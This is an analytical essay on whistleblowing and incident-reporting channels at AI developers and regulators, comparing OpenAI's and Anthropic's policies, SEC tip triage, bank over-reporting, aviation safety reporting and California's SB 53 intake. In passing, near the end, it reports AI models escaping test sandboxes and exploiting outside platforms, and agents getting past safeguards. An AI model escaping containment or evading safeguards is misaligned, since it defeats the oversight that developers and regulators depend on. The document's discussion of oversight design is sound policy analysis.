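Anthropic promises an investigation, but only for a narrower range of concerns. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), which discusses the December 2025 version, notes that other misconduct and breaches of law fall under policies Anthropic had not published. In that version, reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to the company's president. Anthropic has since promised that at least one board member will receive these reports, which is an improvement because a president also has an interest in launches.

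### One report under both procedures

Suppose first that the researcher works at OpenAI, where staff should normally discuss safety concerns in the course of their work. She did that at the meeting where people nodded. If she takes the nods as an answer, the company has already missed her warning.

She goes to the Integrity Line instead. Compliance will probably classify her report as a safety concern, because she doesn't know whether the testers cut the attempts on purpose. Compliance and its experts then ask whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. The head of the launch and the safety leads were all at the meeting and heard her objection. A reviewer who looks mainly at who attended could close the case with the worthless test still in place.

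A more careful reviewer would see that a worthless test doesn't provide sufficient information, however many of the right people relied on it. They could order a second run or take the matter to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The outcome of her report therefore depends heavily on how one reviewer interprets "sufficient". Since OpenAI sets no deadline for safety reviews, even a careful reviewer could finish after 14 April.

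If she works at Anthropic, she first has to show that a weak test might breach the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some specific testing rules with more general requirements, including one that testing match the effort a likely adversary would make. Two attempts without a search tool would clearly fall short of that. Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy, partly because it found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid. More general wording makes it easier for a reviewer to find that nobody breached the policy.

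If she asks informally, she may get a quick and useful answer, but her question might not appear in the quarterly update to the board. If she files a formal report, it goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer unless she chooses another recipient. The officer also approves relevant decisions to deploy models, and may have approved this launch based on the test she criticises. A board member will see the report only if it concerns the officer's own conduct, and it is debatable whether a report about the test does.

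Anthropic has two safeguards that could get a wrongly dismissed report reconsidered. The board receives updates on unsubstantiated reports too, so a director could ask why reviewers rejected the employee's report. The company also shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice that the test was weak. Both safeguards may come too late for a launch in five weeks.

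OpenAI could fix its main weakness by investigating the facts of any safety concern that can be checked, with a deadline for each investigation. Anthropic could send all reports about a launch to someone other than the person who approved it, and accept reports of serious dangers that don't break any rule.

### What outside raters could see

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rated companies' whistleblowing policies on a scale from 0 to 10.

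| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection of reporters | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions on AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The companies scored far better on inviting reports than on handling them. The Future of Life Institute gave every company zero on both acknowledging reports within seven days and providing a formal right of appeal. A company with such scores will collect reports, including false alarms, without a reliable way to find the real warnings among them.

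The scores are now out of date for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both changed their policies in early 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer edition. The scores also rest partly on companies' own answers, which appear in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). OpenAI, for example, said that its whistleblowing staff could hire outside experts without approval. But when asked how those staff got technical expertise, it selected only the authority to consult experts inside the company, not a budget for external ones.

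Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within 7 days and gives a final outcome within 90, and that people who report concerns can go to regulators if it misses these deadlines. It still scored zero for acknowledgement and 2 out of 10 for feedback within three months. It had the highest average in the institute's table, but AIWI cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in which Google finished among the bottom three. Ratings can differ this much when nobody outside a company has seen how it handles the reports it receives.

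AIWI's more detailed assessment of OpenAI's January 2026 policy found that OpenAI had wholly or partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version, including 3 of the 5 AIWI considered critical. AIWI praised the stronger role for Compliance and the separate category for AI safety. It also credited OpenAI with new deadlines, but these appear only in the part of the policy on misconduct, so that credit is too generous for the researcher's purposes.

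AIWI also found that the policy had no appeal process, no measures of how well the channel works and little evidence that Compliance is independent of the Legal department and executives. The policy didn't mention SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, as AIWI acknowledged, and an omission from the policy doesn't prove a breach of the law. But the omissions still matter because employees deciding whether to report can only go by the written policy.

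Neither organisation could see how many reports the companies received, how long reviews took or how often reviewers were wrong. When Anthropic published its December version, it committed to monitoring compliance, which AIWI described as a first among frontier developers. Anthropic has also informally given METR some usage figures. Publishing such figures regularly would be more useful. More than half of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study already published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

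Even less is known about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which AIWI wrote in January 2026 had yet to publish their policies. Google has a public code of conduct with reporting channels. Meta's code mentions a whistleblower policy, but the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy. xAI told the institute that its policy explicitly covers only violations of law, so the researcher would probably have had no clear way to report a weak test there.

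### Who should receive the reports

Compliance staff are a good choice for receiving forms because they know how to keep records, protect names and meet deadlines. They can't judge a capability test without help, and the experts they consult may effectively make the decision. Internal auditors have similar skills and usually report to a committee of the board, so executives find it harder to pressure them. They are also used to checking whether a company followed its own procedures, so they are better suited to assessing claims about skipped tests than forecasts.

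A safety executive such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can understand a report the day it arrives and will immediately recognise many false alarms. But the same person may have to defend an earlier decision, so they should advise on reports about launches and let someone else decide.

The legal department is a poor choice to receive reports, since it also has to defend the company. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center's warning that company lawyers have no duty to pass complaints to the government. Lawyers might also claim that their discussions of a report are confidential, which would make it harder for the reporter to prove retaliation later. The same page cites research in which more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally. Most people try internal reporting first, so this figure doesn't show that it is more dangerous than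 reporting externally, but it explains why employees care who receives their reports.

An ombudsperson is a neutral person, ideally from outside the company, who can hear a concern in confidence, advise the employee and press the company for an answer. This would help employees who trust nobody inside. A hotline from an outside supplier is different, because its reports can still go to company staff. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for an outsourced channel, but OpenAI's own Compliance team manages that channel, the Integrity Line.

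California law doesn't protect reports to private third parties, as Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, and a court might treat an outside ombudsperson as one. The company should therefore name the ombudsperson in its policy as an official recipient of internal reports and promise in its employment contracts not to punish anyone for using this channel.

At a company with a few thousand employees, Compliance or internal audit could receive the forms, and a small group of technical reviewers without launch duties could assess them. An ombudsperson could also take reports. Reports about senior executives would go straight to a board committee. With several recipients, no single careless or conflicted person can block a warning. The same concern may arrive more than once, though, so all recipients should use one case log, with reporters' names stored separately.

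## Setting up a regulator's intake so that it is not flooded

An employee whose company dismisses her warning can take it to a regulator. But a regulator's channel is easier to flood than a company's, because almost anyone can fill in its web form. A company knows who may use its channel and can talk to anyone who misuses it.

The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in the fiscal year ending September 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to Orrick's *SEC releases fiscal year 2025 enforcement results* (2026). In the same year it brought 303 standalone enforcement actions and closed 1,095 other matters without taking enforcement action. Many of these cases began in earlier years or came from sources other than tips, so the figures don't show what share of tips were right. But they suggest that most investigations end without enforcement action, even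 at an agency that sorts its tips first.

### Two people who sent 12,000 tips

About 27,000 of the submissions were whistleblower tips. In its report for fiscal 2025, the SEC attributes roughly 12,000 of these to two people, who had sent over 14,000 of the previous year's total of about 25,000. Excluding their tips, the total rose from roughly 11,000 to roughly 15,000.

| Whistleblower tips (approximate) | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
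|---|---|---|---|
| All tips | 25,000 | 27,000 | +8% |
| From the two people | 14,000 | 12,000 | −14% |
| From everyone else | 11,000 | 15,000 | +36% |

An agency that planned its staffing from the first row would notice a small increase and miss the large one. It would also overestimate how many people had something to report.

Spending two hours on each of the 12,000 tips, as in the earlier examples, would take 24,000 hours, or about 14 full-time staff. In practice, reviewers probably recognise a familiar sender within minutes.

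An agency could put everything from one sender into a single file and read a sample. This saves a lot of time, but it can't show that the file is worthless. If reviewers read 300 of the 12,000 tips at random and find nothing, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% are serious, so the file could still contain more than 100 real warnings. The agency would do better to ask the sender to pick the ten strongest tips and say what evidence supports each. Reviewers could read those in full, and software could flag any later tip that names a new company or includes a new document.

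### Why banks report too much

Reports can also pile up because the law penalizes failing to report. US banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect money laundering. A bank can face a large fine for failing to file, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, received about 4.6 million in fiscal 2023, or more than 12,000 a day. In a 2018 survey of large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for them, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Investigators also search the reports without contacting the bank, so those that led to no inquiry were not necessarily useless.

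The economist Előd Takáts analysed this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank watches its customers' transactions and forms a suspicion that it can't prove to anyone else. It then decides whether to report. The authority investigates some of the reports, and if it later discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. In simplified form, the bank reports a transaction when

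s × d × F > k

where s is the probability that the transaction is laundering, d is the chance that the authority would discover it anyway, F is the fine and k is the cost of filing.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions, ten of which are laundering. Its staff find 100 of them very suspicious, and eight of those are laundering. Another 900 look slightly odd and include 1.5 cases on average. The remaining 9,000 look ordinary and include 0.5 cases on average. A report costs $50 to file, d is 10%, and the authority can investigate 100 reports but can't tell which ones worried the bank most.

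| Fine | Bank reports if s is above | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Cases the authority catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| $1 million | 0.05% | 1,000 | 9.5 | About 1 |
| $10 million | 0.005% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

With the highest fine, the bank reports every transaction, so its reports don't help the authority decide which ones to investigate. The bank also no longer has a reason to examine its customers, since it will report them whatever it finds.

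Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. With a $1 million fine, a fee of $450 would raise the cost of filing to $500 and bring the bar for filing back to 0.5%. The fee has an advantage over cutting the fine, because a large fine also gives the bank a reason to look for laundering.

Takáts found the US record consistent with the model. As penalties increased, banks filed more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering fell. Prosecutions may have fallen because prosecutors had other priorities, however. The example also exaggerates the damage, because real investigators can search reports by name instead of choosing at random. Still, the incentive it describes is real, and US regulators have tried to weaken it. In October 2025, they told banks that no rule requires them to document a decision not to file.

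An AI developer that must report incidents is in a similar position to the bank. If a regulator fined the developer heavily for every incident it failed to report, the developer would report everything. A reporting fee could work for a company with billions in revenue, but an employee should never have to pay one. A company could also cause over-reporting internally by disciplining staff who fail to report a concern, because they would then report every oddity to protect themselves.

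### Reports that machines write

Software can already flood a public agency. In 2017 the US communications regulator, the FCC, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had used software to submit more than 7.7 million of them. Those comments predate today's chatbots, and reviewers could group many of them by their repeated wording, which would be harder if a language model worded each one differently.

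There is less evidence about tips. The SEC's annual report doesn't show how many tips people wrote with AI, or how two people wrote 12,000 of them. The closest evidence is the growth in AI-written False Claims Act complaints and the flood of reports at the free software project curl, where even good reports exhausted the maintainers.

Accurate reports have also overwhelmed a government body. The US National Vulnerability Database, which catalogues software flaws, fell far behind in early 2024. A year later, its staff had returned to about their old pace, but submissions had risen by 32% in 2024 and the backlog was still growing. Most submissions described real flaws, so rejecting false ones would not have cleared the backlog.

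A regulator should ask for details that a stranger is unlikely to know, such as the internal name of a test, the date of the run and where the logs are. It then needs a way to check these details without revealing that someone has reported. It should not filter out text that looks machine-written, because an honest engineer may use a chatbot to write clearly or to disguise her style.

Developers could regularly send the regulator a list of all their dangerous-capability tests, with dates and settings. Reviewers could then check within minutes whether a tip matched a listed test, in which case it probably came from an insider. They should not dismiss a tip just because the test isn't listed. The tip may be invented, but the company may also have left the test out. California already requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally,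 normally every three months, and could build on that requirement.

### The warnings about Bernard Madoff

A regulator can also miss a warning that it has received, read and investigated. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, concluded that the investment manager Bernard Madoff could not have earned the steady returns he reported. He warned the SEC in 2000 and 2001, and in 2005 sent it a long memo entitled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 red flags. One was that Madoff's supposed strategy would have required more stock-index options than existed on the market. Madoff's fraud collapsed in December 2008, after investors had lost billions of dollars.

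The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. The staff who carried them out never properly checked with an independent party whether his trades had taken place. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that would have held the securities. He later said he had expected this to expose him, but the investigators didn't follow it up.

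According to the inspector general, the staff assigned to the case were inexperienced and did not understand the memo well. They were also sceptical of Markopolos because he neither worked for Madoff nor invested with him. Workload played some part, since examiners drafted a request for independent trading data but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. But the main problem was a lack of expertise, since an options trader would almost at once have seen why his point about the options market mattered.

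The SEC's mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since it presumably also received long, technical memos about honest firms that no report later covered. But the case still shows that a regulator needs someone who can recognise an easy, decisive check. The researcher who reported the weak capability test also suggested one, which was to rerun the test with 50 attempts and a search tool. A lawyer who didn't know that a model's score can rise sharply with more attempts might instead spend weeks asking who attended the release meeting.

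### How the SEC sorts tips now

After the Madoff fraud, the SEC set up an Office of Market Intelligence to handle tips, and in 2011 it introduced a single database for them. Previously, offices had kept their own records, so staff in one office might not know about tips another had received.

As the SEC has described the process, staff enter each tip in the database, where lawyers, accountants and analysts review it. They look for other tips and investigations that involve the same people or companies, and link or merge duplicates. A tip about a matter already under investigation goes to the team working on it. Staff send other specific, credible and timely tips to a regional office or specialist unit. They refer matters outside the SEC's remit to another agency. They keep the rest on file, so a tip that looked weak can become useful when a second one arrives.

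When a regulator merges duplicate reports, it has to preserve who said what. Separate reports of the same fault from twenty engineers are much better evidence than twenty reports from one person, but the two cases look identical if the merged record doesn't identify who made each report.

Routing tips also requires specialists to receive them. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, notes that the SEC has a lean enforcement staff and has disbanded some enforcement units. The firm benefits when tips seem to need more attention, but its concern is reasonable. A database can reduce the staff needed to find duplicates, but it can't replace an analyst who understands options.

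### How aviation handles concerns when nobody broke a rule

The SEC looks for violations, so it has little use for a tip that describes a danger but no offence. US aviation has had a separate system for such reports since 1976. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

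The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to the database. Someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless a crime or an accident was involved.

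The system receives around 100,000 reports a year, and at least two experienced aviation analysts read each one. They can call the reporter with questions before removing the name. They combine reports of the same event, alert the authorities to urgent hazards and publish the patterns they find, without having to prove that anyone did anything wrong.

This makes unnecessary reports much easier to handle. Many pilots surely file to protect themselves from a penalty, as banks do, but an analyst can read a routine report and move on without starting an investigation. An unimportant report about a confusing chart can also become useful when 30 other pilots report the same chart.

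A similar system for AI could collect near misses, such as agents that got past one safeguard before another stopped them. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. There are many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, and an account of an unusual test could identify both the company and the team even without names. NASA's staff can't order an airline to change anything. With the same limit, an AI version would help companies learn from one another's mistakes, but it couldn't stop a launch five weeks away.

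### The bodies that receive AI reports

California divides intake among three bodies. Employees can report catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 to the Attorney General. The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents, and its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where members of the public can also submit such reports confidentially. The California Department of Technology takes comments on the law, and its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* directs people to the cybersecurity centre to report incidents.

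The European Union's AI Office has run an online whistleblower tool since November 2025. People can use it in any official EU language and remain anonymous even when they answer follow-up questions.

| | California Attorney General | Cal OES | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from individuals | Catastrophic dangers from covered employees, breaches of law from any employee | Critical safety incidents from anyone, breaches of law from employees | Suspected breaches of the AI Act |
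| Powers | Subpoenas, and lawsuits for penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Can pass reports on, but has no clear power to make a company act | Can demand information, test models, restrict their sale and impose fines |
| Staff | Eight planned for SB 53, mostly legal and support | 1,914 across the whole agency | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work |
| Figures on reports | Annual anonymised summary | Annual anonymised summary, first due on 1 January 2027 | No specific duty to publish figures on tips |

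The Attorney General served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September 2026 as part of an investigation that includes the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But LawAI points out that he has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law. He might therefore be unable to do much about the researcher's warning of a weak test.

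The planned staff are also better suited to lawsuits than to judging such a test. *SB 53* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025) reports the state Justice Department's estimate that it would need $2 million a year for outside consultants and eight staff (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries). The department said it could not do the work without extra money. The consultants could provide the missing expertise if the department can hire people who know frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them.

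Cal OES is much larger, but its size is a poor guide to its expertise. According to *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, 2026), most of its $3 billion budget goes to grants and disaster funding. It also runs the state's emergency telephone system. It is gaining some expertise, as one of the writers of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, now works there. According to the report, California still has to decide how to triage information about AI incidents, among other choices.

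Under the text of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces, Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. That spares it from having to review mass submissions, but a serious warning from an unpaid evaluator could also go unread. Cal OES could at least check every public report for a named test, model or date before setting it aside.

The public portal also poses a risk for employees. When no law has been broken, SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger to the Attorney General but not one who reports it to Cal OES. The portal should explain this before the first question and link to the Attorney General's hotline.

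Confidentiality is also incomplete. LawAI notes that the law doesn't require either body's channel to be anonymous or confidential. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, but both bodies may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list doesn't include the reporter's identity, but the bodies should still remove it from the report unless the recipient needs it and the reporter agrees.

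### Too few reports now, perhaps too many later

Unlike the SEC's, California's incident intake has so far received too few reports rather than too many. A Cal OES official told state lawmakers in August 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that nobody in government knows how often other companies have had similar escapes and kept quiet.

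This could change quickly. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations the state published in November to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let officials order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations follow dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A wider definition would cover more of these incidents. But companies and researchers were already examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour in September, and developers afraid of fines might report them all.

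The planned team could not handle that. If its eight staff each work 1,700 hours a year and spend half of that time on reports, they could process roughly 760 reports a year at the earlier average of about nine hours each, including investigations. Employees are unlikely to file that many ordinary reports, since company hotlines receive very few about product safety. But two filers as prolific as the SEC's would require 24,000 hours of triage, almost twice the hours the whole team works in a year.

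California could therefore require an individual report only when an incident affects someone outside the company or defeats an important safeguard. For other incidents, developers could send monthly counts, grouped by cause, with a few examples. Penalties should be high for hiding a serious incident but low for misclassifying a borderline case, or developers will treat every case as serious.

The EU already varies its reporting deadlines by type of harm. For developers that signed its code of practice, Kodama and Chen list deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers must also update unresolved reports at least every four weeks. This gets urgent facts to the AI Office early, but each incident can produce several documents. Staff need to keep these in one file so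 that they don't mistake them for reports of separate incidents.

### One intake or several

A single specialised intake would make better use of scarce experts. Suppose two agencies can each investigate ten reports a year, and 20 promising ones arrive, each equally likely to go to either agency. On average, almost two will wait at one agency while the other has time to spare. A joint team with the same total capacity could investigate all 20. It would also notice when an employee's warning and a developer's incident report concern the same event, a connection that California's bodies could easily miss.

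But a single intake leaves the employee with nowhere else to go if its reviewers share a blind spot or the politicians who oversee it lose interest in AI. Markopolos found a sympathetic SEC official in Boston, but the case ended up with staff in New York who didn't see its importance. A second agency with its own experts might have seen it.

The best arrangement is probably several places to report that share one case log and one technical team. SB 53 already lets the Attorney General and Cal OES send reports to appropriate state agencies, so they may be able to do much of this without a new law. If one body wants to dismiss a report of severe danger, a reviewer from the other should look at it first. The shared team could also bring in outside testers. The governor has ordered agencies to speed up work on two new laws, which cover independent organisations that assess AI models and a register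 of AI auditors. However, nobody should review a tip about a developer that pays them.

Duplicate paperwork is another problem for developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, while California's SB 53 usually allows 15 days. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, but not compliance with the rules of another state or the EU. A common form would spare developers from describing one incident three times and help regulators match their records.

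### Whether employees should have to report internally first

A regulator could reduce its workload by requiring employees to go to their company first. Companies can fix many problems faster than any regulator, and an internal review may show that a concern is mistaken. New York's general whistleblower law normally requires this. California lets employees choose. The EU's Whistleblower Directive does too, but it tells member states to encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the problem and the employee doesn't fear retaliation.

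A strict rule that employees must report internally first would probably save the regulator little work, because most whistleblowers seem to do that anyway. Suppose 100 employees want to contact the regulator and 80 have already reported internally. The rule affects only the other 20. If ten of them then go to the company, which deals with their concerns, and ten keep quiet, the regulator receives 20 fewer reports and saves about 180 hours, worth $90,000 at the rate used earlier.

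If each of the ten lost reports had a 2% chance of concerning a serious problem, the expected loss would be about $5 million, on the earlier assumption that catching one such problem is worth $25 million. The real loss could be larger, since people may avoid their company's channel because the person in charge of it is part of the problem. The rule would also give a dishonest manager time to alter the evidence.

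Free choice is therefore better, but the regulator can still ask what the company knows and how it responded. If the danger is minor and the reporter agrees, the regulator can send the concern back to the company and ask for an answer within a month. If the reporter fears retaliation or a launch is a week away, the regulator should investigate without telling the company who reported the concern.

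## Testing whether the channel catches real warnings

Anyone who runs a disclosure channel can measure the number of reports, the share that investigators confirm and the days it takes to close a case. These figures don't measure how many real warnings the channel missed, and the channel's failures can make each of them look good.

A company that receives two safety reports a year may be very safe, or its staff may be afraid to report more. If the number of reports falls after a disputed dismissal, fear is the more likely explanation. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Corporate Reputation* says that organisations with active hotlines see up to 46% fewer negative news stories. This is a hotline supplier's sales claim and doesn't prove that hotlines reduce bad press, but it gives executives another reason not to treat a low number of reports as good news.

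A high substantiation rate can mean that people report only what they can already prove. Suppose staff at one company do this, and investigators confirm 9 of their 10 reports. Staff at a similar company report anything that worries them, and investigators confirm 20 of 200. The second company's rate is 10%, compared with 90% at the first, but it has caught more than twice as many problems. Fast handling of reports is just as ambiguous, because a reviewer can close any report quickly by dismissing it.

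To find misses, a company has to look for warnings that its ordinary records don't show.

### Sending test reports

The most direct test is to send the channel a report and see what happens. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, did this with a random sample of 250 large US companies from two stock indices. He wrote four messages, with help from compliance officers to make them realistic. One asked whether the company could let a city council member use its car park for his child's school, although he might later vote on the company's planning applications. The others concerned held-back invoices, a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally, and a manager who gave a client's account to staff who drank with the client. Soltes sent the messages in random order over two months and checked for replies about two weeks after each one.

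Of the 231 companies whose channels he could check, 49 had at least one obstacle to submitting a report, such as a disconnected phone line or a web link that led to a supplier's general page instead of the company's form. One email hotline described as anonymous accepted messages only from company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone told him he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an anonymous report.

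Companies closed or ignored 64 of the 638 messages in his analysis, or 10%. When they did reply, they took less than five days on average. Soltes concluded in 2018 that complaints about companies routinely ignoring reports were overstated. The abstract of the published version, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), instead counts it as a shortcoming of the hotlines that about 10% of companies did not respond in a timely way. Both descriptions are fair, but a channel for catastrophic risks should not leave one message in ten unanswered.

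A company can reply promptly and still handle a report badly. Two companies sent the question about invoices to human resources, although it concerned possible false accounting. Forty-six companies answered the car park question without asking for more details, and their answers were split almost evenly between yes and no. Soltes never followed up, so his study shows whether companies respond, but not whether they would have uncovered real misconduct.

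Anthropic says it periodically tests its hotline. Checking only that messages arrive would reveal a dead link, but not whether reviewers can recognise a weak capability test. To check that, an outside tester could copy the logs of an old capability test, plant a flaw in the copy and report it. The tester should also send reports about sound capability tests, because otherwise reviewers who pass on every report would get a perfect score.

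Triaging ten flawed and ten sound examples would take 40 hours and cost $20,000 if the tester stopped each one before the full investigation. Reviewers who catch 90% of serious reports would catch all ten flawed examples about 35% of the time, while reviewers who catch 70% would do so only about 3% of the time. Catching all ten is therefore good evidence that reviewers catch more than 70% of serious reports, provided the planted flaws are as hard to spot as real ones.

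Planted reports carry risks. Soltes' university worried about liability for fraudulent misrepresentation, so he phrased the messages as questions and agreed not to name the companies. A company that tests its own channel can authorise the deception, but its planted reports should never accuse a real employee. It should tell staff that tests happen, and tell reviewers to treat every report as real until the tester says otherwise, because a reviewer who mistakes a genuine warning for a test could dismiss it.

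Regulators could also run simple checks. Soltes suggested that the FBI call companies' hotlines to see whether they work. California could do the same with the anonymous channels that SB 53 requires of large AI developers.

### Reviewing closed reports again

A company can plant reports to see how reviewers treat invented warnings, and review closed reports a second time to see how they treated real ones. In the hypothetical company's quieter year, reviewers sent about 23 of 200 reports for investigation and closed the other 177. The earlier calculations assumed that four of the 200 were serious, but a real company would have to estimate that number.

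Suppose second reviewers recheck 50 of the 177 closed reports, chosen at random, and one turns out to be serious. If the other closed reports are similar, then

estimated misses = 177 × (1 ÷ 50)

which is about 3.5. But one case is very little to go on. The 95% interval runs from under 1 to about 19, although the true number must be at least 1 because the reviewers found it. If investigators had confirmed four serious reports that year, triage sensitivity could be anywhere from about 17% to 80%.

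Even if none of the 50 were serious, the company could be 95% confident only that it had missed no more than about ten serious reports. The estimate would become more precise as the company rechecked more reports. If four of 200 reports rechecked over four years were serious, and triage had stayed the same, the interval would narrow to between about 1 and 9 misses a year.

Rechecking 50 reports at two hours each takes 100 hours. If the second reviewers reopen five of them, the investigations take another 300. The team had 208 hours to spare, so it would need 192 more, at a cost of $96,000. That is cheap if the review finds even one serious problem that is worth $25 million to catch. The company can act on that problem even if the interval is wide.

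The second reviewers should not know which reports were closed, because people tend to defer to an earlier decision. Staff can hide the earlier decisions by removing the verdicts and mixing in some reports that went on to investigation. They should have every closed report in the highest severity class rechecked, along with a random sample of the rest, then estimate the misses separately for each class. If they rechecked only borderline cases and applied that miss rate to all 177 reports, they would exaggerate the number of misses.

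At least some of the second reviewers should come from outside the company, since insiders may share the first reviewers' assumptions.

### Estimating what nobody reported

A second review can't find problems that nobody reported, but a company can estimate how many there are by comparing two independent sources. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, and if a quarter of the next catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

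For safety problems, the two sources could be employees' reports and an audit that reruns tests chosen at random:

estimated total = (problems reported × problems the audit found) ÷ problems in both

Suppose employees report 12 weak tests over several years and the audit finds 10, including 4 that employees had already reported. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4, or 30. Together, the two sources found 18 different weak tests, so about 12 remain undiscovered. Employees had reported 4 of the audit's 10, which suggests that they report about 40% of weak tests.

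The formula assumes that a problem found by one source is no more likely than any other problem to be found by the second source. This is rarely true, because some problems are easier to see than others. Suppose there are 40 weak tests, 20 with obvious flaws and 20 with subtle ones. Employees and auditors each find 60% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. Each source finds 14 on average, with about 7.4 in common, so the formula estimates a total of roughly 26. That leaves out about a third of the problems, and most of the problems neither source found are subtle.

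The overlap also grows if auditors read employees' reports before deciding where to look, which makes the channel seem better than it is. It shrinks if auditors skip tests that employees have already reported, which makes the estimate too high. Choosing tests at random prevents both errors but doesn't help auditors see subtle flaws, so the company should usually treat the result as a minimum.

Small numbers make this estimate unreliable too. If the overlap in the first example had been 2 instead of 4, the estimated total would have been 60. A company with so few cases should use this method to judge whether unreported problems are rare or common, not to announce a reporting rate.

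### Looking back after an incident

After an incident, a company knows there was a problem, so it can ask who knew about it beforehand, whether they reported it and how far any report got.

Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT who did this after a theft. More than seven hotline calls over two years had pointed to the scheme, but nobody had investigated them properly. The company lost more than $100,000, and the manager thought that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) describes another case, in which the bank Wells Fargo received numerous hotline reports that staff were creating fraudulent customer accounts, and its officers did not follow them up. More reports would have achieved little at either company without better follow-up.

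| What the look-back finds | Where the company lost the warning | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew | Noticing | Monitoring and access to logs |
| Someone knew but told nobody | Reporting | Protection, and staff's trust in the channel |
| A reviewer dismissed the report | Triage | Expertise and second review |
| Investigators could not confirm it | Investigation | Time and access to evidence |
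| Managers knew but did nothing | Action | Who has the power to decide |

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. The access path had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

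Anthropic evidently acted fast once it knew, so a review should focus on the weeks before the tip. Investigators could ask whether other contractors had noticed the problem, whether they knew they could report it to Anthropic, and whether they feared losing their jobs at the labelling company. If no one else had noticed, a better hotline would have made little difference, and Anthropic would have needed better monitoring.

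After an incident, people will be honest about having kept quiet only if they can admit it safely. The company should therefore promise not to punish silence, except where someone helped cause the incident or hid evidence. It should also look for messages written before the incident, because many people will sincerely remember doubts they may not have had. To guard against hindsight, investigators should read similar warnings about tests that turned out to be sound.

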